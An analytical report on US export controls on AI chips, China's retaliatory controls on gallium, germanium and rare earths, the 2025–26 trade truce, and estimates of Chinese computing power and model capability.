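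Legally, this is still a restriction on shipping chips, but no foundry will make chips it cannot ship, so the rule determines who may have advanced chips made. It works as an industrial control on factories in Taiwan and South Korea that the United States does not own. The United States has this power because the foundries depend on American tools and technology. The Allies had comparable power over German factories after 1945 because they occupied the country.

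### Whether the new rule is narrower

A&O Shearman describe the Trump administration's approach as a set of narrower controls aimed at China. The table compares the two rules.

| Subject | AI Diffusion Rule | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Where chip exports need a licence | Worldwide, with an exception for 18 partners | About 45 countries |
| National caps | About 50,000 chips for a middle-tier country, more with assurances | None |
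| Small purchases | Up to 1,700 chips a year without a licence | No general exception in the five new countries |
| Data centres serving restricted companies | Limits mostly on who could receive chips and where | Licence needed worldwide above 758 chips |
| American cloud companies | Limits on the share of computing power abroad | Monthly reports for the five new countries |
| Model weights | Largest closed models | Not covered |

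The new rule is much narrower for buyers in Poland or India, because most of their purchases no longer need a licence and neither country has a cap. A Malaysian university that wants 50 chips is probably worse off, because the new rule generally requires a licence and the AI Diffusion Rule would not have. A large Malaysian data centre might be better or worse off, depending on how many licences officials grant.

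With this rule, the administration has reduced the number of destinations that need licences but expanded its control over how chips are used and who uses them. A data-centre operator in Norway with Chinese customers, for example, must now monitor the threshold for as long as it uses the chips. The rule also covers foreign-made servers containing controlled chips, however small the American share of their value, and the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the five.

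The new rule may be harder to enforce than a national cap, which officials could have applied by adding up export licences. To apply the new threshold, they have to know who is using chips inside thousands of buildings abroad, and most of that information will come from companies that earn money from those users. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, more licensing or a lower status in American export rules, which suggests it expects to need their governments' help.

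### First reactions in Southeast Asia

The rule had been in force for only 15 days on 4 December 2026, so most of its costs are still to come. Nvidia paused orders for advanced chips in Southeast Asia in November, according to Investing News Network. Operators in the region must choose between applying for licences, limiting what their Chinese customers use and finding other tenants. Shipments already on their way when the rule appeared had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

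In the week before the rule, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI processor imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This could help Malaysian buyers obtain licences, because American officials will consider how well Malaysia's government controls diversion.

Satellite makers in Europe responded to similar rules by designing products without American parts. Data centres in Southeast Asia would find it difficult to do without American chips, because Huawei has few to spare and the American guidance of 2025 warned that using Huawei's chips could also break US law. Chinese companies may instead rent smaller amounts of computing power from more suppliers, or buy weaker chips for use in China.

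### Three bills in Congress

John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). But an administration can withdraw a rule as easily as it can issue one, and members of Congress have proposed several laws.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House, would extend export controls to the use of chips over the internet. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, argues that existing controls are physical and do not apply to remote access. The November rule works around this by attaching conditions to the chips, which is probably why operators already serving Chinese companies could lose future supplies under it. The bill would give the government clearer authority over the remote rental of chips.

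The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department track exported AI chips to detect when they leave an authorised country. This would address a gap in the current system, which relies heavily on paperwork and occasional inspections. It would do much less about renting, because a customer in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it.

The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China. The bill is mainly a response to the administration's decisions on the H20 and H200, and would not affect most sales to third countries. Congress had enacted none of the three bills by 4 December, though some of their provisions could become law through the annual defence bill.

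## China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths since 2023

Since August 2023, China has also restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers, magnet makers and arms companies need, often within days of a new American restriction. It began by requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. By October 2025 it claimed authority over foreign products that contained traces of Chinese material.

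### What the minerals do

AI processors are silicon chips, so a shortage of gallium would not stop a foundry from making them. Manufacturers combine gallium with arsenic or nitrogen to make other chips, which handle radio signals in phones and radar or convert electricity in power supplies. Germanium goes into optical fibre, infrared lenses and some high-speed chips. A data centre therefore uses both metals, but mostly in parts other than the processor. Manufacturers use antimony in flame retardants and ammunition, and they use superhard materials such as synthetic diamond to cut and polish other hard materials.

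The rare earths are 17 metals. Adding dysprosium or terbium to a neodymium magnet helps it stay magnetised when hot, for example in an electric car's motor. Chipmaking machines use strong magnets in the motors that position the wafer. Chip factories also buy sputtering targets, pieces of metal whose atoms a machine knocks loose to form a thin film on the wafer. Yttrium compounds protect the inside of etching machines from the plasma that eats away the silicon.

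China's share of world production varies among these materials. In 2025, China produced 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium but only 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). With an elasticity of 3, the formula for the price index after a ban implies that losing all Chinese supply would raise the index tenfold for gallium and by 25 percent for antimony.

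Gallium is also slow to replace because it is a by-product of processing bauxite for aluminium. A higher price therefore increases output only after a refinery has installed the equipment to recover gallium.

### From licences to a ban on sales to the United States

The first controls were narrow. From 1 August 2023, China required exporters to have a licence to send gallium, germanium and 12 related compounds to any country. LexBlog (2023) noted that the rule did not cover finished products containing these materials. Mondaq's *China Places Export Controls On Raw Materials Used In Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) interpreted the rule as a response to the chip controls that the United States and its allies had introduced since 2022.

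Buyers stocked up on gallium before the controls took effect. According to Chinese customs figures in Global Times (2023), gallium exports reached 7.58 tons in July, nearly five times the June amount, then fell to zero in August while officials reviewed export applications. South Korean chipmakers had faced a similar wait for Japanese hydrogen fluoride in 2019.

On 2 December 2024 the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) responded the next day with *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024), which stopped exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, tightened checks on graphite, and banned sales of any dual-use goods to the American military. Under the notice, anyone in a third country who passed Chinese material on to an American buyer could face legal action. Thomson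 Reuters' *China export ban of critical minerals to the US* describes this clause as new in Chinese practice.

The clause did not stop indirect imports. The ban caused shortages, and some American companies brought the metals in through third countries, according to Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025). Sharma (2025) reported in *China lifts gallium, germanium export curbs to US amid trade thaw* that others looked for suppliers in Europe and Southeast Asia. Gallium prices had already risen sharply after China began requiring export licences in 2023.

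A month before the ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete halt to Chinese exports of gallium and germanium would reduce American output by about $3.4 billion. That is roughly 0.01 percent of the US economy, though the loss would fall mainly on a few industries. The ban probably did less damage, because other countries could still buy Chinese metal and some of it reached the United States.

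### The rare-earth licences of April 2025

China's next controls did more harm. In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs on most of the world, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths to any country: samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. The requirement also covered their alloys and compounds, as well as sputtering targets and magnets containing them.

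Car factories soon ran short of magnets. Ford closed its Chicago plant for a week in May, and Suzuki temporarily stopped making the Swift in Japan. Neither company was a target of American or Chinese policy. A car needs only a few kilograms of magnets, but manufacturers cannot finish it without them, so a licensing delay of a few weeks was enough to stop production.

### The October 2025 rule

The licence requirements of 2023 and April 2025 applied to goods leaving China. On 9 October 2025, MOFCOM extended its controls to sales between other countries. *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) would require a foreign company to get a Chinese licence to export certain magnets, parts containing those magnets, or sputtering targets if listed Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. A German firm selling a $2,000 motor assembly to an American customer could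 need a licence because the assembly contained $2 worth of Chinese dysprosium. By comparison, the American satellite rules of 2014 let most foreign satellites contain up to 25 percent controlled American parts.

The rule also covered listed goods that foreign factories made using certain mining, refining and magnet-making technologies. Jones Day's *China imposes extraterritorial export control measures over rare earth items* (2025) calls this a Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule and the first time China had controlled foreign-made goods in this way.

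Officials would normally refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on China's control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by such a company. They would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, or the equipment for either, and on goods for research on AI with potential military uses. The case-by-case rule for chips could have covered every advanced chip factory in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. Sellers would also have had to declare the Chinese rare-earth content to each customer, so that the customer could work out whether its own product needed a licence.

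MOFCOM defended the rule as limited in scope and promised to make licensing easier, according to SMM's *Ministry of Commerce* (2025). Although the list of materials was short, the low threshold and the inclusion of parts and modules meant the rule would have covered a very large number of products, many from companies that had never dealt with China directly.

China suspended the clauses on foreign-made goods before they were due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so nobody knows how well they would have worked. Enforcement would have relied largely on the declarations and on the threat of cutting off companies that lied.

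### The exchange of autumn 2025

Ten days before the October rule, the United States had greatly broadened its own controls. Until then, a subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could usually buy American goods freely if it was not listed itself. The Affiliates Rule of 29 September 2025 automatically extended the restrictions to any foreign company in which listed parties together owned at least 50 percent. Two listed companies with stakes of 30 and 20 percent would be enough, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026) explains. If an exporter knew that a listed company owned part of its customer but not how much, it had to find out or apply for a licence. The rule applied to exporters in every industry and closed a gap in the controls on chipmaking equipment.

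The Affiliates Rule probably influenced when Beijing issued its October rule more than whether it would. The timing and the shared 50 percent test make the Chinese rule look like a direct reply, but Beijing had prepared the legal power a year earlier. Geopolitechs' *China's new restriction on rare earths* traces that power to export control regulations of October 2024 that drew on the American model. China also had a summit coming up, and analysts quoted by CNBC thought it wanted something to bargain with, according to Reporter.gr's *Εμπορική εκεχειρία με ερωτηματικά*.

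Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. On 30 October he and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed a one-year truce. The United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and cut its fentanyl-related tariff from 20 to 10 percent. China suspended its October controls, agreed to buy more American soybeans, and later suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

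### Where each suspension stands

In September 2026 the United States and China extended their trade truce by two months, to 10 January 2027. Mary Lovely of the Peterson Institute for International Economics said in Arab News' *US, China buy time with trade truce as pressure builds* that American officials preferred a short extension because they were worried about deliveries of rare-earth magnets.

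| Measure | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chinese licences for gallium and germanium (2023) | In force |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States (2024) | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Chinese ban on dual-use goods for the American military (2024) | In force |
| Chinese licences for seven rare earths (April 2025) | In force |
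| Chinese controls on foreign goods containing rare earths (October 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US Affiliates Rule (September 2025) | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

In mid-November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* wrongly gave November 2027 as the end of the gallium suspension, which was then due to end on 27 November 2026. A week later, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January 2027 (Global Times, *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items*, 2026), so it outlasts the truce by 17 days.

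The sources differ by at most a day on when the other two suspensions end. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) uses both "until" and "through" 10 January, so the Affiliates Rule could return on the 10th or the 11th. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) lists 11 January as the start date for China's October rule.

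China's April 2025 licensing requirements for rare earths stayed in force, so reports that it had lifted its restrictions were also misleading. As part of the truce, China was to issue general licences for American users and their suppliers, which would in effect remove the controls on these minerals, according to National Law Review (2025). But the licensing requirements were still in place a year later, as Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Beijing can therefore delay deliveries by approving applications slowly, without formally breaking the truce.

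### The cost to China

China gave up very little revenue by restricting gallium. Even at $1,000 a kilogram, well above the price at the time, the 7.58 tons that buyers rushed to import in July 2023 would have been worth only $7.6 million. Rare-earth magnets are a larger business, but still tiny compared with the car and electronics industries that depend on them.

The bigger risk for China is that customers find other suppliers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in MP Materials, which runs a rare-earth mine in California, and guaranteed it a minimum price for neodymium and praseodymium for ten years. Without the guarantee, Chinese producers could drive a new competitor out of business by selling freely again. However, neither element is among the seven that China restricted in April 2025, and the heavier rare earths are harder to find outside China.

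New production takes time. When China suspended its gallium ban in November 2025, Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025) predicted that none of the Western projects would reach a useful scale within a year and that meaningful output was probably years away. China has also started to restrict its competitors. In June 2026 it put export controls on ten American organisations, including the producers MP Materials and USA Rare Earth. The Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* described the controls as largely symbolic for China's magnet exports but likely to raise costs and cause delays for American rare-earth projects.

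The October rule would have added to this risk because it gave manufacturers in Europe, Japan and South Korea a reason to avoid Chinese material altogether, as European satellite makers had avoided American parts. Such a broad rule puts pressure on many governments at once, but it also gives them all a reason to fund alternatives.

### Retaliation as a cost of American controls

Chinese retaliation led the United States to suspend part of its own export control policy, the Affiliates Rule. Bloomberg Government's *US Formally Delays Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the suspension one of Washington's key concessions. The rule had been in force for six weeks. Listed Chinese companies can now buy through unlisted subsidiaries again, unless the seller has reason to suspect diversion.

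That loss is hard to quantify. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that suspending the rule for a year would save 245 licence applications (Federal Register, 2025). This small figure leaves out sales that exporters would have abandoned without applying. Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025) describes turning away affected customers as one way companies were preparing to comply.

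Only part of the damage can be attributed to the chip controls. China's April 2025 licence requirements followed Trump's tariffs, so Ford's lost week of production resulted mainly from trade policy. The 2025 shortages of gallium and germanium have a clearer link to the chip controls, because China imposed its export ban a day after Washington tightened them. The 2022 to 2024 controls on chips and equipment largely remained in place after the truce, although Washington had reversed its H20 ban in the summer of 2025.

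The record is mixed on whether the broadest American measures drew the strongest Chinese responses, as they should have if broad measures provoke more retaliation than targeted ones.

| American measure | What it covered | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 chip rule | Few items, all of China | Licences for gallium and germanium, nine months later |
| December 2024 controls | Memory and chipmaking equipment | Ban on selling three metals and superhard materials to the United States, the next day |
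| April 2025 tariffs | Most goods | Licences for seven rare earths, within days |
| September 2025 Affiliates Rule | Subsidiaries of listed companies, in any industry | Controls on foreign goods containing rare earths, ten days later |
| June 2026 additions to a list of Chinese military companies | Named companies | Export controls on ten American organisations, two weeks later |
| November 2026 rule on remote access | AI chips in data centres worldwide | A threat of countermeasures |

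The tariffs and the Affiliates Rule were the broadest US measures and drew the Chinese responses with the widest effects. When Washington named particular companies in June 2026, Beijing did the same. In August, Beijing responded to further restrictions on Chinese companies by tightening export controls on drones and listing six American organisations, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026).

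The December 2024 controls covered a narrow range of products, but they still led China to ban gallium exports to the United States within a day. A targeted control on a chokepoint can hurt the target state as much as a broad one, so keeping the list short does not protect against retaliation. The remote-access rule of November 2026 reaches data centres worldwide, yet China extended its suspension of the gallium ban a week after the rule came out.

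The timing of US controls may explain China's response as much as their breadth does. China did not have the regulations behind its October 2025 rule until late 2024, so it could hardly have responded to the first chip controls in the same way. In November 2026 it had reasons to wait. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027, and Trump had just helped Jensen Huang, an opponent of strict chip controls, return as head of Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said the response would depend on how much American actions hurt Chinese companies. If so, broad measures are more likely to provoke retaliation only when officials enforce them, because Beijing has little reason to risk the truce over a rule that hurts few companies in practice.

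The truce was already under strain by early December. Washington had proposed a 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods, and on 30 November China imposed worldwide export controls on some advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. If Congress passes the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, with the defence bill, Beijing may have to decide within weeks of the law's passage whether to renew its suspensions. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said that Beijing keeps a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next move on chips goes further.

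## What the controls have done to Chinese computing power and AI

The American controls could limit how much computing power Chinese developers have, how good their models are, and what China's armed forces do with AI. A control can affect one of these and have little effect on the others. A company can train a good model on a small part of the country's chips but lack enough to serve millions of customers. An army may need only a few dozen servers, which a government can set aside even in a shortage.

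### Chinese computing power at the end of 2025

Analysts usually measure computing power in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the fullest breakdown, adding up the chips Chinese companies could use by the end of 2025.

| Origin | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
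| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales estimates, largely from company accounts |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | CNAS's estimate for 2024, plus a simulation for 2025 |
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Shipment estimates for Huawei and nine smaller makers |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | Simulation based on known data centres, with an allowance for unknown ones |
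| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the four |

The simulations repeat a calculation many thousands of times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from a plausible range on each run. A single news story can change the result. The median estimate for chips smuggled in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors accused employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion of servers. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, which worked backwards from what Chinese models need for training and answering users, also came to about 2.8 million.

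Official Chinese figures offer a rough check on ChinaTalk's estimate. A government speech, cited by a ChinaTalk reader, gave 1,590 exaflops for the end of 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). If officials measured this at 16-bit precision, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. But *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reported only 788 exaflops for June 2025 and a forecast of 1,037 for the end of the year, so the speech may have used a wider definition.

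Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median for smuggling of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It blends two estimates. The first, about 530,000, starts from the nearly 300,000 that prosecutors or journalists allege went missing, then allows for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, about 700,000, multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each sells.

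The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which the researchers assumed to be between 10 and 80 percent. Supermicro and Megaspeed, the Singapore company under American investigation, also account for almost nine-tenths of the documented total. The Megaspeed figure is the gap between the 136,000 processors the company imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia found in Megaspeed's data centres, but nobody has shown that the rest went to China. Trade statistics do suggest smuggling to China. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

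Rented capacity is the least certain part of China's computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure, nearly half of all the AI chips sold since 2022, is a limit on what might be available, and there is no evidence that Chinese companies rent that much. Distance doesn't seem to prevent them from training large models on rented chips, because the heavy traffic in training is between chips in the same building. ChinaTalk had doubted that they could do this because of communication delays. One reader suggested that China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are the bigger obstacle. The remote-access rule of November 2026 threatens this rented capacity.

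### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power range from 5 to 15 percent, mainly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives just over 5 percent for the end of 2025, or a little over 1 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million. It counts only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that Chinese companies bought openly. Including smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese makers raises the share to between 8 and 10 percent. Epoch AI later used customs records to estimate that about 10 percent of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States. Including rented chips brings China's share to about 14 percent.

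China's share has been falling and has probably continued to fall in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce about 23 million H100-equivalents during the year, more than the whole world had at the end of 2025. China would have to add 2.3 million to match a tenth of that, but Huawei is likely to produce about 880,000.

### Models a few months behind

Chinese developers trail American ones by much less in model quality than in number of chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, lagged by about four months. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

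Neither figure isolates the effect of the controls. Some Chinese companies keep their best models closed and some open models come from other countries, so a figure for open models is an imperfect measure of Chinese ones. Chinese developers also trained many of their models on Nvidia chips that they bought legally, smuggled or rented, so a small lag may partly reflect gaps in the controls. The Bucy Report pointed out in 1976 that a follower can use methods the leader had to discover. This keeps the lag short even when the follower has far fewer chips.

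DeepSeek, China's best-known AI company, estimates a longer lag of 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, according to minutes of an investor meeting described by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that all the differences in talent, models and applications came down to computing power. DeepSeek has not confirmed the minutes, but Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that it suspended its next funding round days after the remarks spread. Liang had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was speaking to investors whose money would buy chips.

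His other answers make computing power look less decisive. In the version translated in Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, he attributed part of the gap to high-quality labelled data, which American companies had started collecting earlier. He said neither money nor chips determined how fast DeepSeek could catch up. He also thought too many Chinese companies were building the same kind of model, which spread their resources thinly.

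According to the minutes, the chip restrictions and a lack of capital are both to blame. Liang estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, roughly ten times as many as China's most advanced models. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all its new funding, more than $7 billion, on computing power. If he is right, unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would have narrowed this gap but not closed it.

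A lag in months also doesn't measure how many people a company can serve. According to an Asia Society commentary that supports the controls, the Chinese developer Zhipu had to limit new subscriptions to its coding service to 20 percent of the previous daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. American companies are short of chips too, so some rationing would be likely even without the controls. But a company with fewer chips has to ration sooner, and the controls may limit Chinese companies' sales more than they limit the scores of their best models.

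### Whether scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient

In November 2024 the Chinese internet company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, then one of the strongest open models, and said it had trained the model on Nvidia's H20. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined the published code and found several ways Tencent had got more out of limited hardware. Tencent used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the model works on each token. It did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, and it split the model's data among many chips so that no single chip had to hold it all. The paper concluded that better software was defeating controls based on hardware thresholds.

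Their example supports a weaker conclusion. The H20 was legal, so Tencent's success showed that the October 2023 thresholds still allowed a useful chip. Gupta and colleagues also wrote that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, but its total processing performance is only about 15 percent of the H100's. Tencent presumably made up much of the difference with more chips or more time. The main techniques did not result from scarcity in China either. Google introduced the 16-bit number format, and Microsoft wrote the software that divided the model among chips.

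More recent models are better evidence that developers design around a shortage. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, estimates the arithmetic for its training with the standard rule of six operations per active parameter per token. With 35 trillion tokens of text, this gives

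6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = about 10²⁵ operations

A model that used all 1.6 trillion parameters every time would have needed 33 times as many calculations as LongCat, though it would probably have been better. Meituan's engineers stored common word patterns in a large table so the chips could look them up instead of calculating them. They also divided the work among the chips in six ways. LongCat scores well below the leading models in independent tests. Meituan has not said how long the training took or how well it used the chips, and outsiders cannot check its account.

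Supporters of the controls reply that efficiency gains also help the side with more chips. If one side has seven times as much computing power and a new method doubles what each chip can achieve, the ratio is still seven to one once both sides use the method. DeepSeek publishes its models, so American companies can study its methods. Liang answered that American companies have not developed the same skill at cutting costs because they do not need to. DeepSeek's advantage could disappear quickly if they ever needed to.

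According to the minutes, DeepSeek gets comparable results with a twentieth of the computing power of its American rivals. Part of that saving may come from developing its models later. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds each year, a developer 18 months behind would need only about a fifth of what the leader used. DeepSeek's engineering would then account for the remaining fourfold saving.

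How much the reply matters depends on the purpose of the controls. If the United States wants to stay ahead, shared efficiency gains do little harm, because they move both sides forward. If it wants to keep China from reaching a particular dangerous capability, every efficiency gain reduces the number of chips China needs to get there, no matter how many the United States has.

### Military use

There is very little public evidence on military use. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry. Purchasing records do not show what the chips were for, and secret military purchases would not appear in them.

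Even 56 chips could be useful to the armed forces. A published model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, just fits in the memory of a single H100, so a few servers could run many copies to sort intelligence reports or translate documents. Sector-wide shortages are unlikely to prevent work on this scale, since the government can give the armed forces priority, as Russia appears to have done with components for its weapons. The controls are more likely to affect military work that needs a lot of computing power, such as training a leading model from scratch. They could also hold the armed forces back indirectly, by weakening or delaying the commercial models they can use.

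### What China could have bought

The clearest loss of computing power came from buying the H20. Chinese companies spent almost $18 billion on these chips before the restriction of April 2025 and got about 220,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The institutions that C4ADS studied paid about $30,000 for each restricted chip. At that price, $18 billion would have bought about 600,000 H100-class chips, or 380,000 more H100-equivalents than the H20s provided. Smugglers may have delivered more than that difference, but their customers had to pay for those chips on top of the $18 billion.

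The possible loss in 2026 is much larger. Huang estimates the Chinese market at $50 billion a year. If Chinese companies had spent that on Blackwell chips, which cost about $40,000 each and are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100, they would have gained roughly 3 million H100-equivalents, more than three times Huawei's expected output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* considered a similar quantity, 3 million H200s, and calculated that China could not produce that much computing power itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

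Three million is an upper limit, because some of the $50 billion would have gone to Chinese chips and Nvidia could not meet demand from its other customers. Beijing might also have restricted the imports, as it did with the H200, though Chinese officials might have been less determined to avoid Nvidia if Washington had never restricted its chips.

China would also have trailed in an open market because its companies spend less. The customs-based shares give the United States about seven times as much computing power as China. New capacity worldwide is growing about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a sevenfold gap is equivalent to

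ln 7.2 / ln 2.5 = 2.2 years of growth

A commenter in an online discussion, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, estimated that American companies invest four to five times as much as Chinese ones. That difference alone would produce a gap of about 1.6 years, leaving roughly half a year attributable to the controls. This split is crude and relies on an unsourced figure. It also understates the controls' effect if Chinese companies would have spent more if able to buy the best chips.

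### Chip limits and tool limits

The shortfall cannot be divided neatly between limits on chips and limits on the tools to make them, because each has most of its effect when the other is in place. China's lack of EUV machines would reduce its computing power only slightly if it could import as many Nvidia chips as it could afford, and a ban on Nvidia's chips would hardly matter if China could make equivalent ones.

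In 2026 the limits on chips matter more than the limits on EUV machines. Lifting the chip limits would let Chinese companies install better processors within months, whereas EUV machines would take years to make a difference. The control on high-bandwidth memory also has an immediate effect. Of the 1.5 million Ascend processors that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year, only about 240,000 would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Half would use slower, ordinary memory, and the rest would use foreign memory that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in.

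The limits on chipmaking tools become more important towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Together, these would give Nvidia about a hundred times Huawei's computing power in 2028. Much of Nvidia's advantage per chip comes from TSMC, which can already fit twice as many transistors into the same area as SMIC and can keep improving with EUV machines that SMIC cannot buy.

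Software is a separate obstacle. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs, and predicts that developers will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's newest processors could train a model like Kimi K3, one of China's strongest, in about 49 days, while the same number of Nvidia's GB300s might theoretically do it in five. The final training run may take only a fifth of the computing power that a developer uses on a model. Most of the rest goes to experiments, so a slower cluster means fewer experiments as well as a later release.

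### If advanced AI arrives in two years or in ten

If AI able to do most scientific and military planning work arrives around the end of 2028, most of the chips that matter would come from factories that already exist or are under construction. Huawei could not close the gap with Nvidia in time. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China's entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's, according to Epoch AI. Selling China 3 million advanced chips now would help the country far more than anything its own industry could achieve by then. Controls on finished chips, memory, smuggling and rented capacity would therefore be most valuable in this scenario, and the risk that they speed up Chinese toolmaking would hardly matter.

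A lead of a few months could also matter more on this timeline. Liang told investors that AI can speed up AI research and that progress may then become non-linear. If so, a company with many more chips could use its best model to widen its lead. If research does not speed up, Chinese developers might reach the same capability within months, and the controls would mainly limit how widely they could use it.

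With ten years to go, the chips that Washington withholds today matter much less, because most of them would be obsolete or worn out by 2036. China's ability to make its own chips matters more. Epoch AI expects China's domestic EUV machines to arrive only after 2030. The commenter on Huawei's systems thought China had a very serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, partly because it might master EUV by then. Controls on tools, parts and maintenance could delay China's EUV machines, so such controls are more valuable on a long timeline than a ban on selling finished processors.

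CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* argues that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts to smuggle chips and build an alternative to Nvidia. That may be enough over two years, but over ten the United States would also have to use the delay to stay ahead. The drawbacks of the controls, such as the loss of Chinese developers to Huawei's software and the growth of Chinese toolmakers, would also have more time to build up.
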